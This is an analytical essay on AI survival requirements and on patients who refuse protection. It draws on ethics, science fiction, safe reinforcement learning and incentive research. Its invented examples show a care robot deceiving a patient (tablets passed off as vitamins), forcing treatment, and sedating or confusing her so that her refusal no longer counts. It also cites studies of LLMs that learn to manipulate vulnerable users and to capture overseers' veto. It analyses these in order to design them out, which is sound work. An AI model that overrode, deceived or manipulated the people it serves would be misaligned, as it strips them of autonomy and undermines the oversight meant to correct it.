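# When a person refuses the protection of an AI required to keep them alive

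## What it means to require that a person stay alive

A survival requirement is any goal or rule, given to an AI, that a named person (the protected person) must stay alive and well. Someone might build one into a care robot, a heart device or an assistant that runs a sick relative's affairs. Most of the time nobody would notice it, since most people also want to stay alive and well. It becomes a problem when the protected person refuses the protection. Doctors, judges and philosophers have long argued about cases where one human refuses another's protection. When the protector is an AI, someone also has to work out how to write the requirement down.

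A man will probably die of an infection that an antibiotic would almost certainly cure, but he refuses the drug because of long-held religious beliefs that forbid medicines. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used this case to train MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whose patients have refused a treatment. They judged that the health worker should accept the man's decision as final because he is a competent adult, the decision is fully his own, and it is his body.

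The next two examples are invented. A healthy climber is planning a solo winter ascent of a mountain face where one in fifty attempts is fatal, and her AI assistant handles the forecasts, permits and transport. A woman with terminal cancer has perhaps two months left. She has had enough, and she asks the AI that manages her medication to help her die sooner.

All three are refusing, in the sense used here, something that would keep them alive or lower their risk of death, but their situations differ. The man will probably die of something a course of pills would cure, while the climber will probably be fine. The woman will die soon whatever anyone does, and she wants somebody to act, whereas the other two mostly want to be left alone.

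### Four ways to write it

A designer could write a survival requirement as a ban on the AI killing the person, a goal of keeping the person alive, a rule that ranks survival above every other aim, or a limit on the probability of death over some period. These requirements lead to very different behaviour, even though they sound like degrees of the same caution.

A ban restricts only what the AI itself does. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes bans in the constitution it wrote for Claude. It calls these rules "hard constraints". They cover a few high-stakes kinds of behaviour in which Claude should never engage, and Anthropic says they have the advantage of making a model's actions easier to predict and test. An AI under a ban on killing can let the man refuse his antibiotic and let the climber go, because any death would result from the infection or the climb,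 not from something the AI did. The ban affects only the case of the dying woman, because the AI may not give her a lethal dose, however clearly she asks for it.

An AI with a survival goal has a reason to do anything that makes the person more likely to survive, whether the threat is a germ, an avalanche or the person's own decision. It therefore has a reason to get the antibiotic into the man even if he refuses it. His refusal is another obstacle to the goal, and a capable enough system may find ways around it that nobody thought to forbid.

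The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew the underlying distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that rights are "side constraints" on what each of us may do, not goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the standard example, in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. If the rule against killing were meant to minimize killings, A should kill B. Nozick holds that A may not, because each person is bound not to kill, and W's three murders would be W's violations. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* add that this view forbids us to kill but does not require us to prevent others from killing. An agent can therefore always satisfy the constraint by refraining from killing, whereas a goal can never be fully satisfied.

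A constraint against killing does not by itself protect a person who refuses an AI's protection. Nozick saw a similar limit in his argument for side constraints, which starts from the wrong of sacrificing one person for the benefit of another. Locking the climber in her house does not sacrifice her for anyone else, since she is the one who gains if it works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Nozick conceded that his argument would not by itself deliver "a prohibition on paternalist aggression". Likewise, an AI that is forbidden to kill the climber could still lock her door if doing so served another aim, such as keeping her healthy. To protect her refusal, the AI needs a separate constraint against force and deceit.

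Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics contains both a constraint and a goal. The law first appeared in his story "Liar!" in 1941, and all three laws appeared together in "Runaround" the following year, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law's opening words forbid a robot to injure a human being, and a robot can obey this constraint by standing still. The rest of the law, that a robot may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", adds the goal of preventing harm. A robot that stands still may now be breaking the law, so it has to look for harm to prevent.

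In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research station work among low doses of radiation that are safe for them but destroy robots. The robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues, so the station orders robots without the inaction clause, which forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction. These robots no longer attempt the needless rescues, but one could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. Anyone who prefers a ban on harming people because it doesn't override their refusals has to accept or fix some version of this loophole. For example, an AI that has managed a patient's drip for a month and then stops is hard to describe as a mere bystander.

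Asimov's laws also come in an order, which is the ranking form of the requirement. The Second Law tells a robot to obey human orders except where they conflict with the First. The man's "leave me alone" is an order, and it loses. (Forcing a needle into him is an injury too, if a small one, so the First Law is at odds with itself here. Asimov got a good many plots out of conflicts like that.)

The harm done by ranking an AI's aims in strict order depends on which comes first. An AI can obey a top-ranked ban by not doing the banned thing, and still pursue its other aims. But if survival comes first, the other aims have almost no effect, because they matter only when two options are exactly tied on survival, which almost never happens. Even cooking carries a little more risk than not cooking. Jack Williamson worked this out in the story "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots exist "To Serve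 and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They won't let the hero's wife cook, because kitchens have knives and hot surfaces, and they won't let her drive in the country or read novels, which are about unhappy people in danger. When people find this hard to bear, the robots operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel. Williamson began from practically the same rules as Asimov, as Stoddard (2006) points out in *Perfect Servants*, but followed them further into domestic life.

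### Why no version can be absolute

An AI required to keep a person alive, with no end date and no exceptions, will eventually fail whatever it does, because everyone dies. A less literal reading, in which "alive" means "alive for as long as possible", avoids this problem, but adopting it is a substantial choice. It is a bad choice for the woman with two months left, because the AI would always have a reason to do whatever would gain her another hour.

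Requiring that a person never come to harm through the AI, rather than that she never die, is still too demanding. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that we should not insist that a safe AI never harm anyone in any way. Every action influences a great many later events, and some of those involve harm in expectation, so it is unclear that such an AI could do anything at all. Even a ban on killing has this problem. If "killing" includes any act that might contribute to the climber's death, the AI may not book her a taxi. A workable ban needs a threshold of likelihood or some notion of intent.

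Engineers came to the same place from another direction. In safe reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping within limits on damage. The strictest kind of limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the accumulated damage to stay under a threshold with a probability of exactly 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) explains why designers back away from demands like this: the real world is too uncertain for any controller to meet them all the time. The usual replacement is a limit on probability. For a protected person it would read

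P(death within T) ≤ δ

or in words, the chance that the person dies during the period T must be no more than some small number δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the general version, in which the system must stay inside a set of safe states for the whole period with probability at least 1 − δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a paper from 2021, calls δ the "tolerated failure probability" and models failure as a state with no way out, as when a two-legged robot falls over. Death fits that description rather better than falling does.

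The phrase "for the whole period" matters because small risks accumulate. Someone who runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of death every day for a year has about a 31% chance of dying before the year ends. So somebody has to choose both δ and T, because δ means nothing without T.

Suppose the designers have chosen a year as the period over which the limit applies. The climber's ascent carries a 2% risk of death, so ignoring everything else that might kill her, a δ of 5% lets her go and a δ of 1% doesn't. The calculation leaves out her reasons for climbing and her decision to climb, and it would be the same if the danger were a gas leak in her kitchen. The man's refusal puts his risk above any meaningful limit. For the woman with cancer, no plan meets the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) assumes at the outset that some plan satisfies its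 constraint, which is a normal assumption in mathematics but fails at the end of a life. The designers then have to decide what the AI does when no plan is good enough. If they tell it to make the probability of death as low as it can, they are back to a survival goal.

A controller that minimises cost under a limit on the probability of failure may also fail as often as the limit allows, if failing is less costly. Schmid and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the controller has two moves. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer asks for a 25% chance of safety. The standard method picks each move with equal probability and delivers exactly 25%, although always choosing the second would have given 50%. Their remedy is to count only the costs of runs that end safely, so that failing saves nothing. They have in mind cases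 like an airline's fuel bill, where fuel left unused because of a crash should not count as a saving. The problem is more troubling when the controller looks after people, since a dead patient costs nothing to care for. An AI told to minimise the cost of care within a limit on deaths could have a reason to let someone die who never refused anything.

### Alive and well

The AI is required to keep the person "alive and well", but the discussion so far has considered only "alive". Keeping the man with the infection alive also keeps him well, at least if "well" means healthy, whereas keeping the woman alive longer means more days of illness. MedEthEx makes roughly this distinction by scoring the prevention of harm to the patient separately from improvement in the patient's quality of life. In one of its training cases, which scores zero for preventing harm and the maximum for quality of life,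 a man refuses safe surgery for a large benign growth on his face because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The growth has damaged his career and his social life.

The climber is the harder case because nothing is wrong with her, and climbing may be a large part of what makes her life go well. Nozick held that a person can give meaning to their life only by shaping it according to some overall plan of their own. If he was even partly right, an AI that keeps her off every mountain for forty years keeps her alive but makes her worse off. The wording of the requirement doesn't settle whether a designer should take "well" to mean health, comfort, or living as one chooses. On the last reading, overriding a refusal fails the requirement.

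### What an AI can do about a refusal

The AI has many options between doing nothing and using force. It can tell the man what the infection will do and how well the antibiotic works. It can ask why he is refusing, which sometimes reveals a factual mistake. Another MedEthEx patient, for example, refuses a medicine because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The AI can argue with him, and try again the next day. It can alert a doctor or a daughter. It can also go further and hide the climber's car keys, cancel her permit, lock the door, crush the antibiotic into the man's soup, or tell the woman that the drug she asked for is out of stock.

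An AI defers when it lets the person's refusal stand, whether or not it first informs them, questions them or tries to persuade them. It overrides the refusal by acting against it through force, restraint, deception or the removal of options. An AI that argues with the man for an hour but then leaves the pills in the packet has deferred, because his refusal still decided what happened. It would be overriding him by deception if it agreed with him and then secretly put the pills in his soup.

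Three of these responses are close to the line between deferring to a person and overriding them. Persuasion crosses it once it relies on lies or threats. Anthropic's constitution puts the boundary in about the same place. Claude may voice concerns but should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and it must never manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Alerting others is deference if the daughter comes round to talk and her father can still send her away, but the AI overrides him if it calls people whom it expects to hold him down. The constitution also has Claude always refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, but giving someone a number lets them decide whether to call. Declining to book the climber's transport removes no option if she can book it herself in five minutes,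 but it stops her from going if the AI controls the only vehicle.

When a patient refuses treatment, MedEthEx can answer only "try again" or "accept", and it scores trying again as a mild violation of the patient's autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for quality of life and −1 for autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. The totals favour trying again by 3 to −2, but the program doesn't decide by adding scores. Anderson and colleagues had it learn a rule from four cases that their ethicist had judged. Under that rule, it challenges a refusal only when the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would also mean some preventable harm or a large loss in quality of life. Forcing treatment is never an option. The autonomy scale could have represented it as −2, but they left that value out because the dilemma they were modelling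 never goes that far. MedEthEx defers to every refusal in the end because it was built with no way to override one, so it can't be evidence that an AI able to override would choose not to.

That rule depends almost entirely on what "fully autonomous" means, and hospitals face the same question under worse conditions. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes a patient, Ms. J, who declined ventilator support because of false beliefs when her doctors thought she needed it imminently. There was no time to arrange meetings, so the ethics team advised by phone. Everyone on the call accepted that patients may refuse any treatment, including one that keeps them alive. They discussed whether she had capacity, the legal and medical term for the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person can also lose capacity while the decision still matters. If the infection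 makes the man delirious on the third day, he can no longer refuse anything in the sense he did on the first. He might have prepared for that with an advance directive, a set of instructions that a person gives while they have capacity and that applies once they have lost it.

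## How a survival goal treats a refusal

An AI with a survival goal can understand a refusal and still give it no authority. It treats the refusal like bad weather, only as a fact that makes some plans work less well.

### A worked example

This case and its numbers are invented. A retired teacher with pneumonia lives alone with a care robot and refuses antibiotics. The robot's designer has set a limit of 5% on her risk of dying in the next 30 days. The robot has three plans.

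| Plan | Risk of death within 30 days | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect her refusal | 40% | No |
| Inject the drug by force | 6% | No |
| Tell her the tablets are vitamins | 4% | Yes |

The robot first discards every plan above 5%, which leaves only the lie, so it lies. Its other aims, such as saving money or sparing her distress, matter only when more than one plan is left. Even a strong preference for honesty would not prevent the lie if the designer had made it one of those other aims.

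Her refusal did change how the robot overrode her. Force is riskier than deception because she struggles and pulls out the line, so the robot deceived her instead.

The table leaves out honest persuasion, which most people would want the robot to try first. Suppose her risk is again 4% if she knowingly agrees to the drug, and the robot drops the matter if she still says no. This plan meets the limit only if persuasion works at least 35 times in 36 (about 97%). If the robot instead lies when honest persuasion fails, it meets the limit however often persuasion works, because her risk is 4% either way. So the robot may well begin with a patient, truthful conversation, and anyone watching would think it was deferring to her unless she kept saying no and they saw what it did next.

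The designer could drop the limit and have the robot maximise a score instead, such as her probability of surviving minus a penalty, c, for overriding her. Deferring then scores 0.60 and lying scores 0.96 − c, so the robot defers only if c is more than 0.36. If her risk without the drug were 90%, c would have to be more than 0.86. The more dangerous a refusal is, the larger the penalty needed to protect it. A small penalty would protect only refusals that hardly affect her survival, and those rarely need protecting.

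### When every plan breaks the limit

Suppose the designer now forbids the robot to lie. Force is then the best plan left for keeping the teacher alive, but it misses the limit by one percentage point. Since no plan meets the limit, what happens to her depends on what, if anything, the designer wrote for that case.

Anyone who is dying ends up in the same position, even if the robot is allowed to lie. For example, if the infection has reached the teacher's blood three weeks later, her risk of dying within 30 days is 97% with comfort care alone, 88% with forced treatment and 85% with treatment she accepts after the robot deceives her.

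A robot that minimises the violation deceives the patient, or uses force if she is too alert to fool. The next day she is sicker, and the robot repeats the calculation. It can nearly always try something else that lowers the risk by a point or two, so she gets as much treatment as it can arrange until she dies.

The designer could instead penalize the robot for breaking the limit. If the penalty is the same however badly the robot breaks it, the penalty doesn't affect the choice among options that break it, so that choice depends on the robot's other aims. The result might be kind, or it might just use the fewest resources. A flat penalty also has an odd effect in the earlier case where lying is forbidden, because the robot then receives the same penalty for a 6% risk as for a 40% risk.

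If the penalty grows with the size of the violation, the designer has set how much risk counts against other harms. Suppose each percentage point over the limit adds 1 unit of penalty, and imposing treatment on her by any means adds 15 units for the distress and the wrong done to her. The AI now respects the dying teacher's refusal, because deceiving her would lower the risk by only 12 points. Three weeks earlier it would have lied to her, because respecting her refusal would have exceeded the limit by 35 points and the lie would not have exceeded it at all. She was equally firm both times, but the drug would have helped her more the first time.

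Switching to another aim, such as comfort, suits a dying patient better than more treatment she doesn't want. However, the robot switches when no plan keeps the risk of death within its limit, regardless of what the patient wants. Suppose a man wants a heart operation with a 6% risk of death, and his risk without it is 30%. Both risks exceed the limit, so the robot would give him pain relief instead of surgery. An AI that aims for comfort can also override people. For example, it could sedate a dying woman who refuses sedation because she wants to be awake when her daughter arrives.

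### Williamson's robots and Yudkowsky's wish

Jack Williamson's robots prevent people from taking risks, and if people remain unhappy, the robots alter their minds so that they no longer want to. In "With Folded Hands" they ban cooking and driving, and then resort to brain surgery. In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), they also stop scientific research because it is dangerous, and they use a drug called euphoride, which removes a person's worries and much of their memory.

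At the end of "With Folded Hands", Underhill has seen what the robots' operation did to the man who tried to stop them. He tells the machine beside him that he is perfectly happy so that it won't operate on him too. If others hide their objections for the same reason, counting refusals would overstate how popular the robots' service is.

Williamson's robots guard people from harm, including unhappiness, which is a broader task than keeping them alive. A robot with only a survival goal would have no reason to stop people from reading sad novels, but it would still have a reason to close the kitchen and to change the mind of anyone who kept breaking back in.

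*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows how hard it is to specify a rescue. In its example, the mother of someone in a wheelchair is inside a burning building. That person has a device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

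Yudkowsky argues that changing the request to ask for the mother's survival would still not be enough, because the user also cares whether she comes out burned or traumatised, and perhaps whether she has a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway. The essay does not address whether she wants to be rescued.

The Outcome Pump also has a Regret Button, and the device steers away from futures in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. The button was presumably meant to prevent results the user would hate, but the device can also avoid a press by stopping the user from reaching the button.

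Yudkowsky explained in a 2024 note that the essay is about how complicated human values are and does not predict that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them. Current language models can correctly report that people don't want robots to lie to them about tablets. The teacher's robot needs that information too, to come up with a lie she would believe.

### Four repairs

At least four changes to the requirement would stop the AI from treating refusals as obstacles. They work differently for the man who refuses the antibiotic, the climber and the woman with terminal cancer.

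| Repair | Man with the infection | Climber | Woman with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only the AI's own killing | AI lets him refuse, but has no reason to offer the drug | She can go, perhaps without an avalanche warning | AI may not give her a lethal dose |
| Lift the requirement when a valid refusal exists | He can refuse if he passes the test | She can go if she passes the test | She can stop treatment, but the AI gains no duty to help her die |
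| Replace it with a duty to offer help | AI offers the drug and accepts his answer | AI offers forecasts and a guide | AI offers pain relief, which may not be what she asked for |
| Rank refusal above survival | His refusal wins, even if he is delirious | Her refusal wins | She can stop treatment, but asking for help to die is not a refusal |

Reducing the requirement to a ban on killing removes the AI's reason to override people to keep them alive, but it leaves the loophole from "Little Lost Robot". If the climber comes home with a head injury and collapses, an AI with only this ban can leave her on the floor. Even a ban this simple takes judgement to apply. In the woman's case, the AI would have to decide whether switching off a ventilator at her request counts as killing her. D'Alessandro points out that confidence in a rule-following AI can't exceed confidence that its rules are right,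 that training instilled them and that the AI applies them correctly.

If a valid refusal lifts the requirement to keep someone alive, the AI still protects people who want protection and people who can't decide. The man can refuse the antibiotic on Monday, but if he had become delirious without ever considering the matter, the AI could still treat him. This is probably the closest of the four to what most people would want from a human carer. But it depends entirely on the test of validity, and the AI now has a stake in the result.

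If the AI's duty is to offer help, it succeeds by making a good offer, whatever the man answers, so it gains nothing by forcing him. But somebody has to define a good offer, because an AI that also tries to save money does best when people refuse, and it could get more refusals by making its offers at three in the morning or in very small print. Without a limit on how often it asks, the AI could also nag the climber until he leaves the mountain. The duty also doesn't cover what the AI should do when someone is unconscious and can't answer.

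If refusal ranks above survival, nobody has to pass a test before saying no. That protects people from an AI, or a doctor, who thinks that disagreement is a symptom. It also means that the delirious man can refuse the drug he asked for yesterday. But the survival goal still applies whenever nobody has refused. If the AI expects the teacher to say no, it serves that goal better by giving her the antibiotic in her sleep than by asking her. As with the Regret Button, it can avoid disobeying a refusal by preventing one. The designer could require consent instead of the absence of a refusal, but then the AI has a reason to obtain consent by whatever means work.

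### What the AI gains from an invalid refusal

Suppose the designer of the teacher's robot picks the second repair, so that the robot must leave her alone if her refusal is valid and may treat her if it isn't. Her refusal is valid only if she has capacity, understands the illness and is not under pressure. The robot scores 1 if she is alive after 30 days and 0 if she is dead. Its expected score is 0.60 if her refusal is valid and 0.96 if it is invalid, because it can then give her the tablets. The robot therefore gains 0.36 if her refusal is invalid.

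The designer might try to fix this by giving the robot the full score of 1 whenever she validly refuses. The robot would then do slightly better by talking her into refusing, since 1 is more than 0.96. It has nothing to gain either way only if a valid refusal scores exactly 0.96, and the right figure changes with her condition.

The robot could make her refusal invalid without lying. It could arrange the assessment for late evening, when she is tired and muddled, or give her a sedating painkiller an hour before. It could explain pneumonia in sentences so long that she can't repeat the explanation. It could tell the doctor about the day she left the gas on and leave out the crossword she finishes every morning. If the robot does the assessment itself, it could set a very high standard. In each case, it could then treat her without overriding a valid refusal, because her refusal would no longer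 count as valid.

Experiments on training AI to please its users suggest that this could happen in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. The models sought approval from simulated users, so the result doesn't show how often a care robot would do the same. It does show that training can produce behaviour that tests on typical patients would miss. This matters for patients whose capacity is in doubt, because they are seldom typical.

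The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. Results on whether personalising the message helps are mixed. The report also warns that agents may pose greater risks of manipulation because they can act as well as talk. This concern applies to a robot that controls someone's medicines and appointments.

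### Taking the incentive away

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find incentives of this kind using a "causal influence diagram". The diagram has nodes for the AI's decision, its score and the relevant facts in between, with arrows from causes to effects. The AI has an "instrumental control incentive" over a fact if it could change its expected score by choosing how its decision affects that fact, separately from all the decision's other effects. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the fact, to the score.

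For the teacher's robot, with its later choices treated as already settled, the path is

what the robot says and does → whether her refusal counts as valid → whether she gets the drug → whether she survives

so the diagram allows an incentive to control validity. It can't show how strong the incentive is or whether the robot acts on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction: a control incentive is about whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, while intention is about why the AI chose its policy. The robot might have the incentive and never use it, or muddle the teacher without intending to.

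Everitt and colleagues' own example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions earns it nothing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be like and easy to harm it by deliberate influence. When the AI compares possible actions, it counts their effects on its score except those that come through the delicate part. To leave those out, it treats the delicate part as staying as it would have been under some default behaviour.

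One test of the idea uses an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

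For the teacher, the delicate part would be whether her refusal is valid. The robot would calculate as though her assessment will have the same result as it would under, for example, ordinary care from a nurse, so it would gain nothing by confusing her. If the infection made her delirious, the robot could still treat her. The method therefore removes the incentive to confuse her, at least within the model the robot uses to choose its actions.

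Removing the incentive does not make the robot safe. When Farquhar and colleagues made their agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. A robot that accidentally confused the teacher could likewise go on to treat her. In their simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the system recommended articles at random, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. A frail patient who hears the same gentle reassurance from a robot every day may also change her mind, even if the robot has no incentive to change it.

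Someone also has to choose the default. If the default is a robot that says nothing, the calculation uses the decision she would have made knowing nothing about pneumonia. The designers also need a correct diagram and some way to observe her state of mind. Without further assumptions, they can measure path-specific effects by experiment only when those effects are one step ahead.

An AI with no reason to mislead the teacher may have no reason to inform her either. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found this gap in methods that make an AI indifferent to whether a person tells it to shut down, as the score of exactly 0.96 made the robot indifferent to the teacher's refusal. Their own standard has three parts. The AI obeys the instruction, it ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better for them, and shutting down does not leave the person badly off.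 The last part is there because an AI can avoid being turned off by making itself indispensable. The teacher's robot could do the same if refusing its tablets also meant losing the heating and the shopping. (With a refusal, the standard would have to exclude harm from the disease itself, which no robot can promise to prevent.)

Carey and Everitt also show why a correct guess about what someone wants is not enough. In their example, one AI manipulates the user and disobeys the instruction, but still shuts down when it should because it has worked out what the user values. If the user had simply wanted to be obeyed, this AI would have failed them, while an AI that followed the instruction and did not manipulate the user would not have. Their standard is difficult to check directly because doing so requires knowing what is really good for the person, and they acknowledge that a designer who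 knew that would have much less need for instructions.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a more recent paper, tries to separate honest influence from manipulation. Clark argues that "paternalism is coherent" for an AI with a correct goal of human welfare, which has no reason to destroy the people it serves but may still have a reason to manage their power to stop it. Looking for a path in the diagram can't separate the two kinds of influence, because an honest robot also changes people's decisions through what they see it do. Clark's test is whether the AI's best plan would do just as well if people's view of its conduct had to be accurate. If it would, they are trusting the AI. If the plan depends on their view being wrong, the AI has captured their decision. The vitamin story fails this test, and an honest explanation of the antibiotic passes.

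Clark's remedy is to make autonomy a constraint, or to value it for everyone the AI affects, because an AI that counts it only as part of the overseers' welfare can trade it away. If a few overseers hold the veto on behalf of millions, manipulating those few reduces total welfare very little. The teacher is the only person whose welfare her robot scores, so if autonomy is part of that welfare, the harm of manipulating her counts in full. But by the same reasoning, if the doctor who assesses her has the final word, misleading the doctor doesn't lower the robot's score unless its designer has counted the teacher's loss of control as a harm to her.

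The argument assumes an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, and Clark accepts that people disagree about how common such systems are. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, argues that an AI that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades their orders. Such an AI would treat confusing the teacher as bad in itself, a concern that an AI with only a survival goal lacks.

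Training can also limit how far ahead an AI has reason to plan. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of where it seems to lead, but not for what happens afterwards. A theorem in the paper shows that this gives the AI no incentive to control later states and rewards. A robot trained this way would gain nothing by acting on Monday to bring about a failed assessment on Friday. It would still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current step, which is a problem if the overseer also carries out the assessment.

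*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit influence itself. It uses people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about how their own wants and beliefs may change, to restrict what an AI may do while trying to improve their well-being. The teacher might accept a robot that corrects her facts but rule out one that uses her fears to persuade her. No rule has yet proved satisfactory for people whose wishes can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight rules and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too averse to risk, sometimes to the point where the best action under the rule was to do nothing.

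In the meantime, a designer can take the simpler step of giving the assessment to someone the robot doesn't choose and making sure the result doesn't affect the robot's score. The robot will still have some influence, because a doctor who visits for twenty minutes will probably ask it how the person has been all week.

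## When an assistant thinks it knows better than the order

A designer can give an AI the task of working out what a man wants and helping him get it, instead of requiring it to keep him alive. He probably wants to live, and the AI will probably learn that quickly. If he refuses an antibiotic, the AI treats his refusal as evidence about what he wants, which an AI with a fixed survival goal would not do. But the man can also make mistakes, and an AI trying to give him what he wants has a reason to correct them.

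### A robot that learns from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this situation. At each step, a person gives a robot an order and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want things to go well by the person's standards, but only the person knows what those standards are. To show why a robot might sometimes disobey, the paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

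Every action has a score on each of several features, and the person gives each feature a weight. The value of an action is the sum of its scores multiplied by those weights. The robot can see the scores, but it has to infer the weights from the orders. It assumes that the person is "noisily rational":

P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

Here β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and if it is very large, they order more or less at random. In between, they make small mistakes more often than serious ones.

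The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more value the person gets, on average, from what the robot does than from what they ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain has to come from disobeying.

The paper's first theorem describes the best possible robot. It averages over all the weights the person might have, counting those that fit the orders so far more heavily, and picks the action that does best on that average. Its expected advantage over obeying is never negative, because it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The third theorem shows that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Since nobody is perfectly rational, it would sometimes override anyone. It eventually gains most from disobeying the most error-prone people, although it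 learns about them more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence.

These theorems assume that the robot has the right model of the person. A lemma in the same paper shows one way this can go wrong. The robot will never carry out an order unless some weights it considers possible make that order the best action. Suppose the climber can take a safe route, a middling one or a very dangerous one, and her assistant knows about only one feature, survival. She picks the middling route because it is beautiful. The assistant never books it, however often she asks, because no weight on survival makes it the best of the three. The safe route is best if she wants to live, and the dangerous one is best if she wants to die.

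### The antibiotic with one feature and with two

Milli and colleagues don't discuss patients. The following application to the man who refuses an antibiotic is invented, and so are its numbers.

Suppose the robot models a person's preferences with only one feature, survival, on which treatment scores 1 and refusal scores 0. Treatment is then better for anyone who puts a positive weight on survival, so the robot can explain a refusal only as an error or a wish to die. If the designer allowed only positive weights, assuming that everybody wants to live, the robot must interpret every refusal as an error. It would treat the person every time, just like a robot whose goal is to keep them alive.

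A more open-minded designer might start the robot with a 99% probability that he wants to live (a weight of 3) and a 1% probability that he wants to die (a weight of −3), with β at 1. A man who wants to live then refuses by mistake about 5% of the time, and a man who wants to die refuses about 95% of the time. After one refusal, the robot puts the probability that he wants to die at 17%. A mistake is still the more likely explanation, so the robot overrides him. When he refuses the next dose too, the probability rises to 80% and the robot defers. It does so only because it now calculates that he probably wants to die, so it may also not call an ambulance if he chokes.

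Adding religious integrity as a second feature gives treatment a score of (1, 0) and refusal a score of (0, 1). Refusing is then rational whenever the man gives religious integrity more weight than survival, even if he wants very much to live.

| What he cares about | Weights (survival, integrity) | Probability before he refuses | Probability after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living, with no religious objection | (3, 0) | 94% | 44% |
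| Living, but his faith more | (3, 6) | 5% | 47% |
| Dying | (−3, 0) | 1% | 9% |

This robot defers the first time he refuses, because it now estimates a 56% chance that refusing is right for him and the stakes are equal either way. It also still estimates that he almost certainly wants to live, so it would call the ambulance.

The result depends heavily on the 5%, because the robot defers to a first refusal only if it initially put the chance that he would mean a refusal at 4.7% or more. If the designer had put the chance of his religious belief at 2%, the total would have been 3%, and the robot would have overridden him. So the robot might defer to a member of a large church at the first refusal but make a member of a small one refuse twice.

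### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues tested a robot that has the wrong list of features. In their simulations, the person had ten randomly drawn weights and chose among ten actions with random scores, with β set to 2. The robot used the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, regardless of how common such weights are.

When the robot's list included unnecessary features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but it still did better for the person than a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. The paper concludes that designers should err towards including too many features. The antibiotic example suggests why, since each extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order.

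Extra features are a drawback when the robot has only one refusal as evidence. A man who refuses because of a false rumour about the drug looks the same as one who refuses out of conviction, so the robot may defer to both.

No designer can list every reason someone might have for refusing treatment, so it would help if the robot could notice when its list was too short. The paper proposes a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. If the list has the right features, the robot should nearly always agree, because a maximum likelihood robot follows a first order if any weights could make that order best. If it often disagrees, something is probably missing and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were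 missing, and just as well when they weren't.

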